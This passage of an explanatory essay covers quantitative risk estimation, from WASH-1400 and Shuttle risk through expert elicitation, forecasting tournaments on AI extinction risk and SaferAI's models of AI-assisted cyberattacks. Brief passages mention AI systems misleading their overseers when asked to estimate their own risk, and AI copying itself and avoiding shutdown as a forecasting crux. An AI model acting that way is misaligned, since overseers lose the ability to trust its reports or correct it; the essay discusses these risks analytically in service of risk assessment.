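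Defenders of the study thought that, if anything, it had overstated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a report by Science Applications, Inc., which had itself worked on WASH-1400, concluded that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and could not be more than 4 times too low. But it agreed with the reviewers that the study had understated the uncertainty, and concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), which compared the predictions with the operating record, cited another industry report that agreed the uncertainty was understated but disputed that it was "greatly" understated.

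The estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year can now be checked against a longer record. By the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, 0.7 cores should have melted in that time. The actual number depends on how melted cores are counted.

| What counts as an event | Events | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of 1 in 20,000 |
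|---|---|---|---|
| Each melted core at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 6.9 |
| Each melted core at Chernobyl and Fukushima | 4 | 1 in 3,625 | 5.5 |
| Each accident, taking Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 4,833 | 4.1 |

The atmospheric chemist Jos Lelieveld and two colleagues used the count of four in 2012, because they were interested in accidents that spread fallout widely. Someone testing WASH-1400 itself could object to all three rows, because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors. That restriction excludes Chernobyl, a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, and Fermi 1, an experimental breeder reactor near Detroit that melted some of its fuel in 1966. Excluding Fermi 1, the United States has had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. But a single event is compatible with any rate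 from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. The plants also changed after 1979, so the early years may be of little use for estimating the risk in later ones.

Fukushima also complicates the count of accidents because a single tsunami knocked out the power at three reactors. Counting them as three independent trials is wrong, but counting only one hides the common-cause failure that critics had warned about. WASH-1400 had expected tidal waves to add little to the risk, while Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among the common causes that need their own defence.

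On any of these counts, the team's estimate, made without any core melts to go on, was within a factor of ten of what happened later. That is better than most people would have expected in 1975. But the reviewers were right about the error bars. If the world record is a fair test, the estimate was four to seven times too low, which is about as large an error as the study's stated uncertainty allowed, or larger.

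### The Space Shuttle

Rasmussen's methods came partly from NASA, but NASA made little use of them on the Shuttle. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch gave one reason in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989. In the 1960s a contractor had calculated that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back was below 5%, and NASA's leaders decided that such numbers could only do harm. The estimate was far too pessimistic, since six of the seven landing attempts succeeded and every crew came home. NASA turned instead to qualitative reviews that listed critical parts without estimating how often they would fail.

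The Shuttle *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight, in January 1986, after a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters leaked. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have expected to lose one Shuttle in nearly 300 years of daily launches.

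The boosters had a reference class in earlier solid-fuel rockets. An Air Force safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of those rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that careful inspection might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that the earlier rockets had carried no people. They used a requirement in place of an estimate, saying that the chance of success for a vehicle with a crew was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

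Managers also took comfort from flights that had come back damaged. On several missions, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints, in one case a third of the way through, and some people described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint.

Shortly before the shuttle fleet retired in 2011, Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA used 30 years of flight data and a full set of event trees and fault trees to estimate the past risk at about 1 in 12 for the first flight, 1 in 10 around the time of *Challenger* and 1 in 90 at the end. Even the engineers had been too optimistic. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had yet identified its main causes, and most of the improvement followed the two fatal accidents. These estimates were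 made with hindsight and may be somewhat high. If the risk was 1 in 10 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights before *Challenger* was only 8%. But a twofold error in the retrospective estimate would be small compared with the error in the managers' estimate, which was too low by a factor of about 10,000.

### Terrorists who read the defence plan

WASH-1400 left out deliberate acts, but the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment had to include them because it ranked 28 germs and toxins by the danger they posed in terrorists' hands. It used an event tree in which the early branches represented the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use and what to attack, and the later ones represented whether they could obtain, make and release the agent. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, including the decisions.

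A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, rejected this approach in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). Terrorists watch what the defenders do and choose accordingly, whereas a valve does not fail more often because someone has reinforced the pipe next to it. The probability of each attack therefore depends on the defences that the assessment is supposed to help select.

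An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose experts think that terrorists would choose agent A with 70% probability and agent B with 30%. An attack succeeds 40% of the time with A and 30% of the time with B, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected toll per attack is 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 300, or 370 deaths. A vaccine then cuts the success rate of A to 4%. If the probabilities of choosing A and B stay the same, the expected toll falls by about two-thirds, to 118. But terrorists who hear about the vaccine will switch to B, so the expected toll falls by less than a fifth, to 300.

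The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected this and other faults. The alternatives it proposed included a decision tree, in which the attacker picks whatever best serves his aims at each choice, and the use of game theory or optimisation to find the attacker's best reply to every possible defence and then choose the defence whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible would choose A if there were no vaccine, for an expected 400 deaths. A vaccine against B alone would save nobody, because they would choose A anyway. Under the original tree, that vaccine would have appeared to save 81 lives per attack.

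These methods have their own weakness, because the analyst has to know what the attacker wants and how well informed he is. Real terrorists are also often bad at optimising. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax and botulinum toxin before it killed people with the nerve agent sarin. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended event trees on roughly these grounds, arguing that probabilities are a reasonable way to express what defenders do not know about an attacker. The two positions are partly compatible, because an analyst can put probabilities on the attacker's aims and knowledge and recalculate his choices whenever the defences change. The committee's argument does rule out fixing those choices once and using them to compare defences.

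### What carries over to AI

Jackson and colleagues name WASH-1400 as a direct inspiration for AI risk models, and current models of AI-enabled cyberattacks also multiply estimates for successive steps. The strongest reason to copy this method is that splitting up a problem can help even when the total is unreliable. Lewis and colleagues trusted the study's ranking of accidents more than its absolute numbers, and the untested valves illustrate why. A model of a cyberattack could likewise show which step holds most attackers back, and so where a more capable AI system would do the most damage. The reviewers recommended using the trees to map possible accidents "without pressure to quantify" where data were too thin for numbers.

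The practice of writing down assumptions also carries over to AI. The reviewers could discredit the control-rod estimate only because the team had recorded how it got from 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. NASA's managers gave no calculation that anyone could check. Even so, much of WASH-1400 was so hard to follow that it hampered reviewers, and NRC notes that its staff sometimes evaded cogent criticism or failed to acknowledge it. NRC also records that it set up a special committee of American and foreign experts to review its late-1980s update of the study. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

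The component data are much harder to replace. Rasmussen's team could look up how often a pump failed in a chemical works, because a pump in a reactor is much the same machine. A trained AI model has no separately designed parts, and no other industry has spent decades running whatever makes it refuse dangerous requests, so there is no failure rate to look up. This matters more for loss of control, where the AI system's behaviour is the unknown, than for misuse, where many of the steps have precedents.

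Nuclear engineers also had a physical limit on what could go wrong. A large release of radioactivity required molten fuel, so the team could search backwards from that one event to look for the causes of every serious accident. Jackson and colleagues say that advanced AI has no equivalent, because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. They describe an attempt by Wisakanto and colleagues to adapt the method by replacing the list of components with a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and areas of impact. Assessors trace paths forwards from these and backwards from the possible harms, then give a band of risk instead of a single probability. The list makes the search more systematic, but nobody can show that it is complete, and AI has far more paths to harm that assessors could miss than a reactor does.

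Rasmussen's estimates also depended on a design that stayed roughly the same. His team studied two reactors and applied the results to 100, which the reviewers criticised because reactors differ. The team refused to multiply its figure by the 1,000 reactors that some people expected by 2000, because it expected plants built over the next 25 years to be different. AI developers release new models every few months, and attackers can switch to whichever one has the weakest safeguards. A risk model for AI can keep its list of steps from one release to the next, but someone has to estimate many of the probabilities again.

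## How are expert judgements collected, combined and checked?

Those probabilities usually come from experts, and the quickest method is to ask one of them for a number. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) describe how experts tend to latch on to irrelevant figures, give too much weight to events they can easily recall, look for evidence that supports their first thought, and end up too confident. Expressing knowledge in numbers is also a separate skill. A virologist can know a pathogen very well and still have no practice in judging whether a laboratory step has a 5% or a 20% chance of failing.

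Researchers designed structured methods to reduce these errors and leave a record that others can check. Before anyone answers, the organisers decide who will take part, what each question means, how the experts will express their uncertainty and how to combine the answers. ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, written for health economists, describes five commonly used methods. They differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and whether the final number comes from agreement or from a formula.

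### Delphi and IDEA

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. Between the rounds of a Delphi survey, a facilitator sends the experts an anonymous summary of their numbers and reasons. Anyone whose answer is far from the rest has to justify it, and the organisers hope that the answers will converge. Beard and colleagues warn that some participants may move towards the group just to avoid spoiling the agreement. If so, convergence is poor evidence that the group is right.

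In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first investigate the question and make private estimates. They then see everyone's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who checks that they all understand the question the same way and gets them to test each other's evidence. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these with a formula rather than seeking consensus. Murray and colleagues use this protocol for their models of cyberattacks.

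In the full version, the expert answers each question in four parts. Suppose the question is how many hospitals in a country will have to close a ward next year because of ransomware. The expert gives the lowest plausible number, then the highest, then a best guess, and then says how confident she is that the true number is between the first two. Starting with the extremes makes it harder to settle on a favourite number and draw a narrow range around it. *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* recommends a similar "outside-in" order.

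Because experts choose their own level of confidence, the organisers have to convert the ranges before comparing them. If the expert answers 20, 80 and 40 with 50% confidence, the usual conversion to an 80% range stretches each side by 80/50:

lower limit = 40 − (40 − 20) × 1.6 = 8  
upper limit = 40 + (80 − 40) × 1.6 = 104

The expert sees the converted range and can change it if it does not match her beliefs. This conversion works badly for rare events. If an expert's best guess is a 1% probability, her lowest value is 0.1% and her confidence is 50%, she would get a lower limit of −0.44%, which the organisers would have to replace with zero.

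Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on the Great Barrier Reef. They asked 76 people about 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those their peers had recommended. Relying on a group was safer than relying on an individual, since six of the eight randomly assigned groups were more accurate in the second round than three-quarters of the individuals.

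Discussion also helped modestly. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. Some of the largest corrections probably came from people who had misread a question. These results are a good reason to use the protocol, but the participants were predicting familiar quantities a few months ahead.

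Experts on catastrophes may refuse to answer. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease for the probability that a natural disease would kill a billion people. At first they disputed that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it. The others reached reasonable agreement. A facilitator who pushes this hard could also push experts towards the answer he expects, so outsiders need a record of the conversation as well as the numbers.

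### Cooke's classical model

Hemming and colleagues gave every participant equal weight. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, had proposed giving more weight to experts who do better in a test. In his "classical model", experts answer the questions of interest together with calibration questions from their field. They don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst does or soon will. For each quantity, the experts usually give three values, which they believe the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The lowest and highest values form a 90% range.

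Two scores determine each expert's weight. The first measures calibration, and Colson and Cooke (2017) call it "statistical accuracy" in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With ten questions, such an expert would have three or more true answers fall outside her 90% ranges about 7% of the time, and five or more about 0.16% of the time. The second score is informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

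The model weights each expert by multiplying their scores for statistical accuracy and informativeness. Suppose Anna misses three questions out of ten and Ben misses five, but Ben's ranges are half as wide, which roughly doubles his informativeness. Anna's combined score is 0.07 × 1 and Ben's is 0.0016 × 2, so she gets about 96% of the weight. The model also sets a minimum for statistical accuracy, chosen to give the combined answer the best score, and gives no weight to anyone below it, which might include Ben.

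Many experts do as badly as Ben. *Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015. Luck does not seem to explain why some experts scored better than others. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If the good scores had been luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones, but the chance of luck alone producing the observed differences was below one in a million.

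The best check would be to compare the experts' judgements with the true answers to the questions of interest, but analysts rarely get those answers. Instead, they use 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke used this method and found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later raised the count to 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do at least this well by chance about twice in ten million tries.

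The weighted combinations were better mostly because they were more informative, with narrower ranges than the equally weighted ones. Their statistical accuracy on the test questions was somewhat lower (an average score of 0.43 against 0.54). That is a good trade-off for many purposes, but a regulator who mainly fears being unprepared for a disaster might reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weighting. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem of testing the weights on fresh questions, found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but none in a set of 40. All of these tests removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the result on the missing question. Cooke objects that this method is biased against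 his model, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight for the test on that same question.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubted that weighting experts unequally helps much, because expertise is hard to measure reliably. A 2015 reply with the same title criticised them for not using the public data on how experts had performed. Those data favour unequal weights, but much of the supporting analysis comes from Cooke and his collaborators, and its main measure of success is the one the weights were designed to maximise.

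### Calibration questions for something that has never happened

Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the questions of interest, so the two sets should be as similar as possible. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer calibration questions about the same subject whose answers will come out soon after the exercise, and use known facts from a neighbouring subject only as a last resort. In one of their examples, a parasite had only recently appeared in one species of oyster, so there were no data on its effects. The analysts based their calibration questions on the same parasite in another species of oyster and a related parasite in the same species.

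For some steps of an AI-enabled attack, analysts can test experts on similar questions whose answers will soon be known. They could ask cybersecurity experts how many machines in a test network an AI system will break into next month, or ask biologists how many volunteers will complete a laboratory procedure with an AI system's help. It is much harder to think of such a question for human extinction. Beard and colleagues suggest testing people on short-term AI milestones, but they see no obvious way to tell how success at short-term forecasts relates to success at long-term ones.

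Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities depend on each other. Modelling an attack requires both skills, because the chance of each step depends on the steps before it.

Very small probabilities are also hard to check, even with ideal questions. If an expert gives each of many unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance, the rule of three implies that about 300 of them must fail to happen before the record can rule out a true chance of 1%. No panel of experts on AI catastrophes has such a record.

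### Pooling 0.1%, 1% and 25%

Imagine three experts who put the probability of some AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 25%. The arithmetic mean is 8.7% and the median is 1%. A third option is to convert the probabilities into odds and take their geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. A 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3, so the calculation is

∛(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/3) ≈ 0.015, or a probability of about 1.5%.

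The rules also react differently when one of the experts changes their mind.

| Pooling rule | Original estimates | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | Highest rises from 25% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.7% | 8.7% | 17% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 0.15% | 2.1% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The highest estimate dominates the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to extremely low estimates, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. If these estimates were yearly probabilities of a $1 billion loss, an insurer would need at least $87 million a year to cover the expected loss using the arithmetic mean, but only $10 million using the median.

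The arithmetic mean is right if one of the three experts has the correct model and nobody knows which. Geometric pooling makes more sense if each has part of the evidence and their errors tend to be multiples, such as ten times too high or too low. Colson and Cooke note that it is also "externally Bayesian", which means that if all the experts revise their estimates in the same way when new evidence arrives, the analyst gets the same result by pooling before or after the revision. But they warn that geometric pooling concentrates belief where the experts agree, which can make the result overconfident.

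For a catastrophe, it seems safer to start with the arithmetic mean, because a decision-maker should not dismiss a 25% estimate just because two other people disagree. Whichever rule the analyst picks, readers also need the three original estimates, because an 8.7% that everyone agrees on is very different from an 8.7% that averages such different estimates. Some researchers prefer to report a lower and an upper bound, called belief and plausibility, instead of a pooled number.

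Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can produce a range that none of them believes. Suppose one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts think is very unlikely to contain the true value. Cooke and colleagues advise averaging the full probability distributions instead, which would spread the result from 0 to 11. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to the true figure of 200.

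Medians can also mislead when analysts estimate a risk in steps. Suppose three experts put the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 1%, 50% and 90%, in the same order. The median for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives an overall risk of 25%. But multiplying each expert's own estimates gives 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. An analyst who takes medians before multiplying may therefore get an overall risk that most of the panel would reject.

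### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the US-based Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 people to estimate the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The group included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants first made estimates alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

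The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to bring the two groups' estimates together. The estimates did not converge, despite months of discussion and the prospect of prize money.

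By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI systems went on to achieve on three benchmarks:

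| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the three results had been independent, the chance of all three would have been about 2.3% by the experts' estimates and 0.13% by the superforecasters'. But the same language models improved on all three tests, so one mistake about the pace of progress could explain all three misses, and the 0.13% figure makes the superforecasters look much worse than they were. FRI now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, and in 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Its forecasters on biological risk had erred in the same direction.

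Estimates of very small risks also depend on how the organisers ask the question. In a survey of the public that FRI published in 2023, people who gave percentages put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 5%. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was about 1 in 15 million. Experts' answers would probably vary less than those of these respondents, who had no special knowledge. But the difference is so large that an extinction estimate from any survey is hard to interpret without the exact wording of the question.

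### Sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why people disagree so much about AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI might cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100, and 11 who thought this very unlikely. The worried participants were all experts in the field, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, talked, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds.

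At the start of the project, the worried group's median estimate was 25%, 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%. By the end, the estimates were 20% and 0.12%, still about 170 times apart. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. The best crux the organisers found was whether, before 2030, independent testers would see evidence that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Resolving that question would have closed only a small part of the gap.

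After so many hours of discussion, misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining disagreement. The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics' median probability of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years was about 30%, compared with 40% in the worried group. So the sceptics mostly doubted that the danger would come soon. They thought AI would develop slowly and society would have time to respond, whereas the worried participants expected very capable systems within decades. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the project as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration.

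The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so we can't use it to estimate how common either view is among experts. It also gives no reason to average the two views. A pooled estimate that depends mainly on how many people the organisers invited from each camp is less precise than it looks.

### Does accuracy over three years help with 2100?

FRI found no clear relationship between people's skill at short-term questions and how high they put the long-term risks, so the near-term results can't settle the dispute. Experts in the tournament were less surprised by AI progress, but that gives little reason to trust the worried experts more.

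Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about world events in the near future, so their records may not show how well they can estimate AI risks further ahead. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters' success fell significantly when they forecast more than 12 months ahead, though it was unclear whether this was a limit of these people or of forecasting in general.

Forecasts of AI-enabled harm depend partly on how soon AI systems acquire certain abilities, and forecasters have now had several chances to check their predictions of that against the results. Those who keep expecting too little should raise their estimates of near-term capability. This correction matters a great deal for forecasts of next year's losses from cyberattacks, but less for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because most of the century would remain whether a milestone arrived on time or five years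 early. The extinction estimate depends more on whether powerful systems would escape control and whether people could stop them, and the benchmark questions did not test anyone's judgement of either.

### Language models as simulated experts

Gathering panels like these takes months, and few people understand both AI and, for example, the methods of ransomware gangs. Murray and colleagues give this shortage as their reason for trying language models as estimators, which they did after checking the models' answers against those of human cybersecurity experts. Typically, the analyst gives a model the same briefing a human would get and tells it to answer as a particular kind of specialist. The analyst asks for a range and the reasons for it, repeats this with other roles, and pools the results.

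Forecasting with a language model costs little enough that analysts can repeat it every time a developer releases a new system, which they can't do with a human panel. They can also word the same question in fifty different ways to see whether the wording changes the answer. Some evidence suggests the forecasts are useful. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news articles and used a language model to forecast events, and it came close to the combined accuracy of human forecasters on competitive platforms. However, those questions had answers within a fairly short time, so, as with the superforecasters' records, it is unclear whether the accuracy would extend to longer-term questions.

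A large simulated panel can look more reliable than it is. Averaging works because different people make different mistakes, but fifty roles played by one model draw on the same training and probably share most of their errors. If the correlation between the errors of any two panel members is 0.8, a panel of 100 is worth only about 1.25 independent experts:

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.8) ≈ 1.25

Ten human experts with a correlation of 0.2 would provide about as much information as 3.6 independent experts. Both correlations are invented, and human experts who read the same papers also share mistakes. Even so, asking the same model to play more roles will hardly help, while using models from several developers might.

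Asking an AI system to estimate the risk from AI is also circular. In the mildest case, the model may underestimate what a new model adds to an attack, because its knowledge of AI comes from texts about older, weaker systems. The same experts who underestimated progress wrote many of those texts. The problem is worse if a developer asks a model how much it would help an attacker, because any gap in its knowledge of its own abilities would distort the answer. For loss of control, one of the dangers is that an AI system misleads its overseers, and a low estimate from such a system would provide no reassurance.

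Cooke's approach offers a partial check, because an analyst can score a language model on calibration questions like any other expert. The answers must become known only after the model's training ended, and the model must not be able to look them up, or the test will measure memory instead of judgement. A model that scores well could reasonably help with estimates for the ordinary steps of a cyberattack, where an analyst can find suitable questions. An analyst cannot test either a language model or a human expert this way on a catastrophe with no precedent.

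## How is an AI-assisted cyberattack turned into an expected loss?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine SaferAI models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model gives an expected loss per year in US dollars, first for attackers who get no useful help from AI and then for attackers with increasingly capable AI systems. The method has six steps: choosing the scenarios, splitting each one into factors, setting a baseline without AI, picking test scores that indicate what an AI system can do, asking experts how much AI changes each factor, and simulating the total. Many of the numbers came from human and simulated experts.

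### Choosing nine attacks

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. The team classified attackers on an existing five-level scale, from hobbyists with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Four cybersecurity experts helped narrow the many possible combinations to nine.

The weakest attacker in the set is an amateur who uses fraudulent emails to divert invoice payments. Others steal data, sell access to networks, flood a bank's systems with traffic, hold small or large companies to ransom, or cut off power from a small or large electricity company. The strongest is a state agency that steals weapon designs from a defence contractor.

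The team favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and kept only those in which they expected AI to help noticeably. This is a sensible way to find data and use scarce expert time well, but it means that finding uplift in most of the nine scenarios is poor evidence that AI helps with most cyberattacks. It also leaves out attacks that nobody attempts today, such as Murray and colleagues' example of amateurs targeting a uranium plant. The baseline number of attempts is zero, so multiplying it by any factor still gives zero, even if AI might make some attempts possible.

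### $102 million a year without AI

The most detailed scenario involves gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt it and demand a ransom. The expected loss depends on four factors: the number of gangs, the number of attempts each gang makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per successful attempt.

To estimate the chance of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. They left out an aim if failing at it would not end the attack, or if another step already covered it. They gave preparation a 100% chance of success, because a gang that fails to prepare never makes an attempt. The remaining nine steps have most likely values between 50% and 90%:

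0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 6.4%

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. The team assumed that 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack. They rounded the total harm down to $0.8 million:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Most of these inputs are less certain than they look. The 50% in the chain is a judgment, with a range of 20% to 90%, based on how many companies have monitoring software and how many have staff to respond to its alerts. The 30% comes from two firms that track ransom payments, but in a survey by the security company Sophos, 56% of victims said they had paid and got their data back. The team suspected that respondents had described their worst incident.

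Murray and colleagues also checked whether the gangs' income was plausible. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they think work in this trade earned as much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year worldwide. One estimate of the actual total for 2024 is $813 million. The rough agreement is reassuring, but it tests only the product of the factors, and half as many attempts with twice the success rate would produce the same income. The check also covers only the ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the loss.

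Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), the older method for estimating cyber losses, multiplies much the same factors. SaferAI's method also makes each factor depend on what an AI system can do. FAIR's architect, Jack Jones, told banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy, according to *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says*. A range of $10 million to $1 billion is accurate if the true loss lies inside it. By that standard, the precise figure of $102 million is almost certainly wrong, and the range around it matters more.

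### From a test score to a probability

Nobody has measured how much AI raises a gang's chance of succeeding at each step of an attack, so the team used key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that serve as indirect evidence. They looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple-choice or a language model marked the answers. The two they kept were Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles like those used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which tests whether an AI system can detect, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

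The team then chose five tasks from each benchmark and ranked them by difficulty. They ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so language models ranked its tasks in four ways and the team combined the rankings. An AI system's level is the hardest task it can complete. This is approximate, because AI systems sometimes fail an easy task and pass a harder one.

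For each level, the experts estimated what each factor would be if the attackers had an AI system that could do every task up to that level. Ten factors and five levels made 50 questions, and the experts answered each with a range and their reasons, over two rounds. The team did not ask them about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached, nine agreed to take part, and they covered only the ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, in the roles of five kinds of specialist.

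Some factors are reasonably linked to their benchmark, and others only very loosely. A system that can exploit real software flaws probably helps a gang break in. But the team also used BountyBench to estimate how many gangs there would be, and Cybench to estimate how large a ransom they would get. They justify using Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, and better encryption might give the gang a stronger negotiating position. They concede that ransom size is probably not closely related to either benchmark.

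For most steps, a trial in which some people attack test networks with AI and others without it would give better evidence than the experts' answers. Murray and colleagues agree, but point out that such trials are expensive and that nobody can run a realistic one involving a state espionage agency. The experts' answers also cover abilities that no system had at the time, so an analyst can look up the answers for a new system's level of ability without convening the panel again.

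### Why small improvements add up

Changes in several factors multiply into a much larger change in expected loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. AI raises that chance to 70% per step, doubles the number of groups and lets each group make 1.5 times as many attempts. Each successful attack costs $1 million.

| | Without AI | With AI |
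|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per group | 32 | 48 |
| Chance of success at each step | 50% | 70% |
| Chance that all five succeed | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 161 |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $161 million |

An attempt is 5.4 times as likely to succeed, although each step is only 1.4 times as likely to succeed. Together with the extra groups and attempts, this makes the expected loss about 16 times as large.

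Murray and colleagues use logarithms to calculate how much each factor contributes to such a rise, because the logarithms of multiplied factors add up to the logarithm of their product. In the example, the higher chance of success accounts for 60% of the increase, the extra groups for 25% and the extra attempts for 15%. A defender could use this breakdown to decide whether to spend money on blocking attacks or on deterring attackers.

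The $161 million estimate is also based on the assumption that every group has unrestricted use of the AI system. SaferAI makes the same assumption in its models, on the grounds that determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. This factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because groups that can't get the AI system will keep attacking without it. If safeguards prevented nine-tenths of the extra $151 million, the expected loss would be about $25 million. Applying the factor to the full $161 million would give about $16 million, which is too low.

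### When the steps succeed or fail together

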